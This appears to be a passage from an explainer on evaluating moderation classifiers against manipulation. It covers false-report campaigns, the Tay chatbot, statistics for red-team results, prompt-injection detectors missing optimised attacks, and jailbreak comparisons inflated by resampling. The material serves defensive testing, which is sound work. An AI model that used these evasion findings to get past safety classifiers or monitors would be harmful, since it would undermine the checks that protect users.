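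Suppose wrongful removals rose by one a week, from 40 in week 1 to 51 in week 12, then jumped to 70 in week 13 and kept rising by one a week to 73 in week 16. If the earlier trend had continued, there would have been 52 in week 13, so the jump is 18. Subtracting the average of the first 12 weeks, 45.5, from 70 would give 24.5, which wrongly includes growth that began before the campaign. Even 18 could be a wrong estimate of the campaign's effect if the operator also retrained the model in week 13.

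Regression discontinuity designs compare cases just above and just below a cut-off. With a threshold of 0.70, the classifier flags a post that scores 0.701 but not one that scores 0.699, though the two posts are probably much alike. If outcomes differ sharply between the two groups, the flag is probably the cause.

TeBlunthuis, Hill and Halfaker (2021), in *Effects of Algorithmic Flagging on Fairness*, used this method on 23 language editions of Wikipedia. A classifier gave each edit a score from 0 to 1 for how likely it was to damage the article, and a tool showed coloured flags to volunteer moderators when the score passed certain thresholds. The researchers looked at edits with scores within 0.03 of a threshold and counted how many another editor undid within 48 hours. They allowed for the gradual rise in reversals as scores increased, so that only a sudden jump counted as an effect. These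 are their estimates for English Wikipedia:

| Flag | Edits undone just below the threshold | Edits undone just above it |
|---|---|---|
| "Maybe damaging" | 5.5–5.8% | 16.8–17.7% |
| "Likely damaging" | 24.3–25.8% | 46.1–48.7% |
| "Very likely damaging" | 72.1–73.5% | 79.5–81% |

The first two results are strong evidence that the flags changed what moderators did. The third is weaker evidence, because on some editions bots automatically undo edits above that threshold.

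At the lowest threshold, a flag raised the share of edits that were undone from 4.6% to 14.3% for registered users, but only from 13.5% to 19.2% for people without an account. Moderators seem to have noticed edits by registered users that they would have overlooked without the flags. However, among registered users, the effect was much larger for those without a profile page, who are usually newer, so the flags didn't consistently reduce the extra suspicion that newcomers face.

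TeBlunthuis and colleagues did not directly measure whether the reversals were right, so they counted how often a third editor restored an edit that somebody had undone. For people without an account, flags at the two higher thresholds made such restorations slightly less common. The results also apply only to edits near the thresholds, and they don't show how introducing the tool changed moderation overall. The researchers tried to measure the overall effect with a before-and-after comparison, but the number of reversals varied too much over time. An operator using an interrupted time series to measure a small campaign could have the same problem.

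The Wikipedia study's method measures the consequences of a flag, not why scores have changed, and the study wasn't about manipulation. The method also assumes that people can't precisely control which side of the threshold they land on. TeBlunthuis and colleagues considered this reasonable for Wikipedia edits, but it often fails for reports. If a platform hides any post with 20 reports, a group can keep reporting a post until it reaches 20, and posts with 19 and 20 reports would then no longer be comparable.

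An unusual number of posts with exactly 20 reports could be a sign of such a group. But if users can't report a post after it disappears, honest reports will also stop at 20, so the operator should compare the number of these posts with the number in a quiet month.

### Documented cases

The best-known case of users manipulating a learning system is Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which launched on Twitter and two messaging services in March 2016 and was posting racist and sexist messages within a day. Microsoft blamed a "coordinated attack", according to CNN (2016). Users could make Tay repeat anything by telling it to "repeat after me", which required no learning. Tay was also supposed to learn from its conversations, so users may have taught it some of its other messages. CNN's report doesn't establish how many, and no classifier is known to have changed.

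Meta has disclosed several networks that abused its reporting tools. *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* (Gleicher, 2021) describes one in Vietnam that sent hundreds, and sometimes thousands, of complaints about individual critics of the government. The network used mainly real and duplicate accounts, so a search for fake accounts would have missed many of them.

Nimmo and Agranovich (2022) write in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report, First Quarter 2022* that a Russian network repeatedly reported people in Ukraine and Russia for invented violations. According to Euronews (2022), the network had about 200 accounts, which coordinated mainly through a cooking-themed Facebook group with about 50 members.

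The Indonesian network that Meta removed later that year was larger, with about 2,800 accounts, groups and pages. According to Nimmo and colleagues, it mostly targeted members of the Wahhabi Muslim community. The network's members disguised their targets' names by replacing letters with numbers. They also sometimes created fake accounts in real people's names and used them to report those people for impersonation. A search for repeated text could miss the disguised names, but overlapping targets would still be visible in the reports.

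Meta reports that groups in these three networks tried to get people removed, but it doesn't say how often they succeeded or that the false reports changed a classifier. It does say that it adds the methods of such networks to its automated detection, but it does this deliberately, as a defence.

Individuals can also abuse reporting systems for money. PetaPixel's *Scammers Are Extorting Instagram Users With Bogus Copyright Strikes* (2026) relays a BBC investigation in which the owner of a history page describes getting several false copyright claims at once from one email address. He paid $50 to have them withdrawn and immediately received more. Meta later restored the affected content. The scheme abused a complaints process, and there is no evidence that it changed a classifier.

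Most reports may still be honest despite these cases. The Yahoo Answers study examined 10 million abuse reports from 2012 and 2013, all of which human inspectors had checked. Users who made more reports also tended to make more valid ones, with correlations of 0.80 for questions and 0.92 for answers. Kayes and colleagues concluded that users generally weren't abusing the system, even though it didn't limit reports or penalize false ones.

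That conclusion is plausible, but a correlation doesn't give the share of reports that were right. If every user were right exactly 30% of the time, the correlation would be 1. A small campaign of false reports would also barely affect the correlation. If 1,000 accounts each made ten false reports, those would account for only 0.1% of the 10 million reports.

The number of reports against a user was a poor guide to their behaviour. Only about half of the 1% of users with the most reports lost their accounts, partly because people who post more also receive more reports. When the researchers counted only valid reports and adjusted for how much each user posted, the figure rose to about 64%. About 40% of all suspended users had never been reported. An operator that relied only on trusted reporters to counter false reports would therefore still need its classifier and random samples to find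 such users.

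## Judging the results and reporting them

An operator tests a classifier to decide, for example, whether to release a repaired version or buy a competing product. A raw result like "no successes in 300 attempts" isn't enough for that decision. The operator also has to know how much luck could have affected the result, and how many harmless posts the classifier flagged to achieve it.

### When no attack succeeds

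Suppose a tester makes 300 independent attempts and none succeeds. If each attempt had a chance p of success, the chance of 300 failures in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

A classifier that lets through more than 1% of attempts would let through at least one of 300 more than 95% of the time. When no attempt succeeds, dividing 3 by the number of attempts gives an approximate 95% upper limit on the true rate, so an operator who wants a limit of 0.1% needs about 3,000 attempts without a success.

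Attempts are seldom independent. Suppose the 300 attempts are ten patterns with 30 variants each. If the classifier blocks one variant of a pattern, it will probably block most of the others. The usual correction is the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per pattern and ρ is the correlation between their results. With an assumed correlation of 0.5:

design effect = 1 + 29 × 0.5 = 15.5

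effective number of attempts = 300 / 15.5 ≈ 19

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/19.4) ≈ 14%

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calls this a first-order heuristic because the design effect corrects the variance of a rate, not the chance of seeing no successes. Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, which gives each pattern its own success rate. At a correlation of 0.5, the chance that all 30 variants of a pattern fail is (1 − p)(1 − p/2)(1 − p/3) … (1 − p/30). For ten patterns, raising this to the tenth power and setting the result to 5% gives an upper limit on p of about 7%.

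| Correlation | Effective number of attempts | Limit from the effective number | Limit from the beta-binomial model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 77 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| 0.5 | 19 | 14% | 7% |
| 1 | 10 | 26% | 26% |

The simpler method is more cautious here, but by either method the original 1% limit is much too low. The operator can't estimate the correlation from this test, because 300 failures are compatible with any value. The estimate has to come from an earlier test in which some attempts succeeded. Without one, the operator should report the limit for several values of the correlation.

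Testing more patterns with fewer variants each helps more than using a better formula. If the tester spread the same 300 attempts over 60 patterns with five variants each, the beta-binomial limit would fall from 7% to about 2%, assuming the same correlation.

For adaptive attacks, Kaur counts a whole campaign as one trial, because an expert who learns from each of 100 messages hasn't made 100 independent attempts. In the adaptive test of the invented platform, the attacker could make up to 40,000 attempts on 400 posts. Those attempts count as at most 400 trials, and fewer if the attacker reused tricks from one post on another.

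The strength of the evidence from a failed campaign also depends on the attacker. Suppose a campaign would beat 90% of weak classifiers but only 10% of acceptable ones. A failure then multiplies the odds that the classifier is weak by (1 − 0.9)/(1 − 0.1), or one ninth. If the same campaign would also beat 85% of acceptable classifiers, a failure multiplies those odds by only two thirds. The operator can estimate the success rate against weak classifiers by attacking classifiers with known weaknesses. The rate against acceptable classifiers is harder to estimate, because somebody has to decide which classifiers are acceptable.

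### When some attacks succeed

Correlation also affects the margin of error around a success rate. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends clustered standard errors, which account for similar results within a group. For ten patterns, the calculation amounts to comparing each pattern's number of successes with the average.

Suppose 30 of the 300 attempts succeed, all of them variants of one pattern. If the attempts were independent, the standard error of the 10% success rate would be 1.7 percentage points. But the average pattern had three successes, so one pattern had 27 more than average and nine had three fewer:

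√(27² + 9 × 3²) / 300 = 9.5 percentage points

Even this figure is unreliable with only ten patterns. If every pattern had three successes, the formula would wrongly give a standard error of zero. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on testing the cultural values of language models, cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups.

### Comparing two success rates

An operator can compare two attack success rates if both tests used the same inputs, attacker, query budget, success rule and denominator. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) shows that published comparisons of attacks on chatbots often don't meet these conditions.

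In one study, a new attack succeeded on 89% of harmful requests, compared with 31% for an older attack. But the new attack collected 392 responses to each request and used the most promising one, while the older attack collected only one. If a chatbot has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer in each response, it has about a 98% chance of giving at least one harmful answer across 392 responses. The new attack may have done better mainly because it had more tries.

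Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They sent each unaltered request to a chatbot 50 times, at a setting that made its answers more random, and got at least one harmful answer to 83% of the requests. The best attack in an earlier study had reached 88% against the same chatbot, although the two studies used different graders. A test of rewrites should therefore include a control that resubmits each original post as often as the attacker submits rewrites. The control matters most for language models, whose decisions can vary between runs.

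The inputs also have to be real violations. The researchers read ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from the earlier study and found that answering would clearly break the provider's policy in only one case. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. Grading errors can also make two systems with the same true success rate look different. In one of the researchers' examples, the true rate is 50% for both systems, but the results from a grader with 80% accuracy on each are 46% and 60%.

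Two classifiers can have different denominators even when testers start with the same posts. Suppose both receive 1,000 violating posts:

| | Caught before rewriting | Hidden by rewriting | Attack success rate | Still caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 900 | 270 | 30% | 630 |
| Classifier B | 600 | 120 | 20% | 480 |

Classifier B has the lower attack success rate but catches fewer violations under attack. Before the attack, it may have caught only the most blatant posts, which are harder to disguise. The operator should report both columns and compare the classifiers on the posts that both caught before rewriting. McNemar's test suits this paired comparison.

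Readers can't check a report's results if it leaves out the counts. Kaur reviewed nine public safety documents from AI developers and found only one rate of harmful outputs reported with an exact numerator and denominator. Even exact counts can be ambiguous. Anthropic's document for its Claude 2 chatbot reported harmful responses to four of 328 prompts, but the chatbot had answered each prompt five times, so readers can't work out how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful.

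Comparing how often two classifiers can be manipulated usually takes far more data than setting an upper limit for one. By Kaur's calculations, 299 independent attempts without a success are enough to rule out a 1% success rate at 95% confidence. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1% to 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 attempts on each classifier.

### Correcting for many comparisons

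Suppose an operator tests 20 features for overreaction, and none of them affects the classifier. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a feature counts only if its p-value is below 0.25%. The p-value is the chance of a result at least as extreme as the one observed if the feature has no effect. This correction keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, but it can miss real effects. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the features it selects. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares the first with 0.25%, the second with 0.5%, the third with 0.75% and so on. It selects every feature up to the last one whose p-value is below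 its cut-off.

If the four smallest p-values are 0.1%, 0.4%, 0.6% and 3%, and the rest are above 5%, Bonferroni selects one feature and Benjamini–Hochberg selects three. Benjamini–Hochberg is better for choosing what to investigate, because a false alarm only creates some extra work. Bonferroni is safer for a public claim that a particular feature causes wrongful removals.

Upper limits need a correction too. If testers make 300 independent attempts with each of 20 kinds of attack and none succeeds, the 95% upper limit on each kind's success rate is about 1%. The operator has to raise each limit to about 2% to have 95% confidence that all 20 hold together. The number of tests used in this correction should include any that the team ran but left out of the report.

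### The price of a stricter threshold

A classifier that blocks everything can't be evaded, so operators should always report robustness together with the false-positive rate. The AUC, described in the section on overreaction, can't replace that rate because it doesn't depend on where the threshold is set.

*A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Jia, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that PromptGuard had an AUC of 0.92 on one set of inputs but flagged 89% of the harmless ones. Another detector, Attention Tracker, had an AUC of 1.00 on a different set but missed 69% of the attacks. A better threshold would probably have caught most of those attacks, but the operator has to choose the threshold before they arrive. A better threshold also might not have stopped an attacker with inside knowledge. On the first set, Attention Tracker caught all of the fixed attacks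 but missed 96% of those that the researchers had optimised against it.

If the hypothetical platform adopts a stricter threshold and its false-positive rate rises from 1% to 2%, it wrongly flags another 9,900 posts a day. At two minutes per post, reviewing them adds 330 hours of work a day.

In return, the platform catches more violations. Assume that the catch rate rises from 90% to 93% for ordinary violating posts and from 61% to 75% for posts by authors who make up to 100 attempts. The benefit depends on how many authors do that:

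| Share of violating posts from such authors | Extra violations caught a day | Extra harmless posts flagged per extra violation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 33 |
| 5% | 355 | 28 |
| 100% | 1,400 | 7 |

For an operator who considers a missed violation ten times as bad as a wrongful flag, the stricter threshold is worthwhile only if about 63% or more of violating posts come from determined attackers. For death threats, a miss might reasonably count as 100 times as bad, and the stricter threshold would then be worthwhile even with no such attackers. Setting a separate threshold for each rule therefore makes sense where the classifier allows it.

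### A release rule for repairs

Before testing a repaired version, the operator should write down the limits it has to meet. The version then goes through these checks:

1. Replay every saved attack, and allow no critical one to succeed.
2. Have people who didn't design the repair attack fresh posts, with the same budget as before. The designers are likely to test for the fault they already had in mind.
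3. Run random harmless posts and the paired tests through the old and new versions.
4. If the repair changes how the system uses reports or other feedback, rehearse a coordinated campaign again.

The SecWest talk abstract *Teaching a Model to Read the Attacker's Goal* describes a similar rule for prompt classifiers, in which a retrained model ships only if it still catches enough attacks and keeps false positives within a set limit. The abstract gives no results.

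On the invented platform, the adaptive attacker's successes fell from 128 to 101 out of 400 after the retraining described earlier. This is a drop of about 7 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 13, so the retraining probably helped. Six of the saved rewrites still work, but none of them is critical.

Suppose the operator had decided that the false-positive rate could rise by at most 0.1 percentage points. On 10,000 random harmless posts, the new version adds 30 flags and removes 10, so the rate rises by 0.2 points, with an interval from 0.08 to 0.32. On the live platform, that would mean 1,980 more wrongful flags a day. The decision also changes on more identity-term pairs, up from 75 to 142 out of 1,000.

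The operator should therefore send the repair back to the engineers. They could raise the threshold to remove the extra flags, but some attacks would start working again, so the engineers would have to repeat all the checks.

If false positives had stayed within the limit, the operator could have released the new version. Its catch rate against this attacker is about 67%, which is below the platform's 80% minimum but better than the old version's 61%. The weakness should stay on the list of open problems until the classifier reaches 80%.

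### Why one robustness score isn't enough

Managers and customers often want a single number. Suppose the operator averages one result for each of the three weaknesses:

| | Old version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| Identity-term pairs with no change in decision | 92.5% | 85.8% |
| Attacked posts still caught | 68.0% | 74.8% |
| Harmless slogan posts still allowed after a campaign with 0.25% of the training data | 54.0% | 54.0% |
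| Average | 71.5% | 71.5% |

The repair left the average unchanged, but made the classifier harder to evade and more likely to flag harmless posts. Attackers find it harder to post abuse, while members of the minority have more of their harmless posts removed.

The average also depends on arbitrary choices. Testing a campaign with 0.1% of the training data instead of 0.25% would raise the third result from 54% to 89% without any change in the classifier. An operator who needs a summary can grade each weakness as pass or fail and release the version only if it passes all three.

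### What law and standards require

The main EU rule, Article 15 of the AI Act, requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle (European Commission, *Article 15*). It sets no pass mark and leaves the Commission to encourage benchmarks and measurement methods. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, but Article 15 doesn't require them to declare an attack success rate.

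Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers the three weaknesses unevenly. It explicitly mentions attacks on training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes, including those used for evasion. It also requires providers of systems that keep learning to limit feedback loops from biased outputs. But its main cybersecurity duty concerns "unauthorised third parties", so it may not cover users who file false reports, because they have permission to use the report button. Article 15 doesn't mention overreaction to harmless inputs, although its general duty to make systems resilient to errors may cover some cases. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also identifies legal shortcomings in these provisions.

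The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026) postponed the high-risk rules. Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the laws in Annex I. Systems in use before those dates generally fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. Providers and deployers of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must in any case comply by 2 August 2030.

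Annex III covers areas such as recruitment, credit, education, biometrics and law enforcement, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). It doesn't list ordinary spam filters, social-media moderation or chatbot request screening, so Article 15 generally won't apply to them. Article 15 probably does apply to a classifier that screens job applications. Other laws, including the EU's Digital Services Act, may apply to a platform's moderation.

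A classifier that Article 15 doesn't cover can still matter under another part of the AI Act. From 2 December 2026, the amended Act bans image generators that can foreseeably produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, unless they have adequate safeguards. The amendment's introductory text lists content classifiers among the possible safeguards. It says the safeguards should demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce the abuse, including when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. A provider relying on a classifier would therefore be wise to keep the results of its evasion tests.

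The amendment also affects tests for overreaction. In exceptional cases, operators may use sensitive personal data, such as users' religion, to detect serious bias, even in systems that aren't high-risk. They must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, wouldn't be effective, so artificial sentence pairs are a sensible place to start.

European standards for the Act are still being prepared. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) explains that once the EU lists them in its Official Journal, providers who follow them will be presumed to comply with the corresponding duties. Legal 500 warns that the new dates are fixed regardless of when the standards appear. The amendment also allows high-risk systems to satisfy the cybersecurity part of Article 15 by meeting certain conditions of the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, but they must still meet the accuracy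 and robustness requirements.

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have published related documents, including ISO/IEC 24029 on the robustness of neural networks, ISO/IEC TS 4213 on measuring classification performance and ISO/IEC 42001 on managing AI within an organisation. These can help an operator organise its tests, but following them isn't enough by itself to qualify for the EU's presumption of compliance.

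### A one-page report

Several items in the template below come from Kaur's, including the unit of analysis, the exact counts and the correlation between attempts. The entries describe the repaired version of the invented platform's classifier.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Decision to make | Whether to replace the current version |
| System tested | Shadow copies of both versions, with live filters, threshold and account rules; version numbers and test dates |
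| Attacker | Automated; knows the published rules; sees only whether a post stays up; up to 100 attempts per post |
| Success rule | The rewrite passes the classifier, and two of three raters agree that it breaks the same rule and conveys the same message |
| Unit and correlation | One post; note near-copies and any tricks reused between posts |
| Overreaction | Decision changed on 142 of 1,000 identity-term pairs; current version, 75 |
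| Saved attacks | 6 of 128 still work; none critical |
| New adaptive attack | 101 of 400 caught posts escaped, or 25% (95% interval 21–30%); current version, 128 of 400 |
| Coordinated activity | With 0.25% of the training data, a group gets 46% of harmless slogan posts flagged; current version, 46% |
| Random harmless posts | 120 of 10,000 flagged; current version, 100; rise of 0.2 points (0.08–0.32), limit 0.1 |
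| Human red team | Hours worked, people involved, and findings by severity |
| Number of comparisons | All features and attacks tested, including those with no effect; correction used |
| Not tested | For example, images, other languages and private messages |
| Decision | Not released: too many new false positives and more overreaction |
| Next step | Revise the repair and repeat every check; name of the person responsible and date of the next test |
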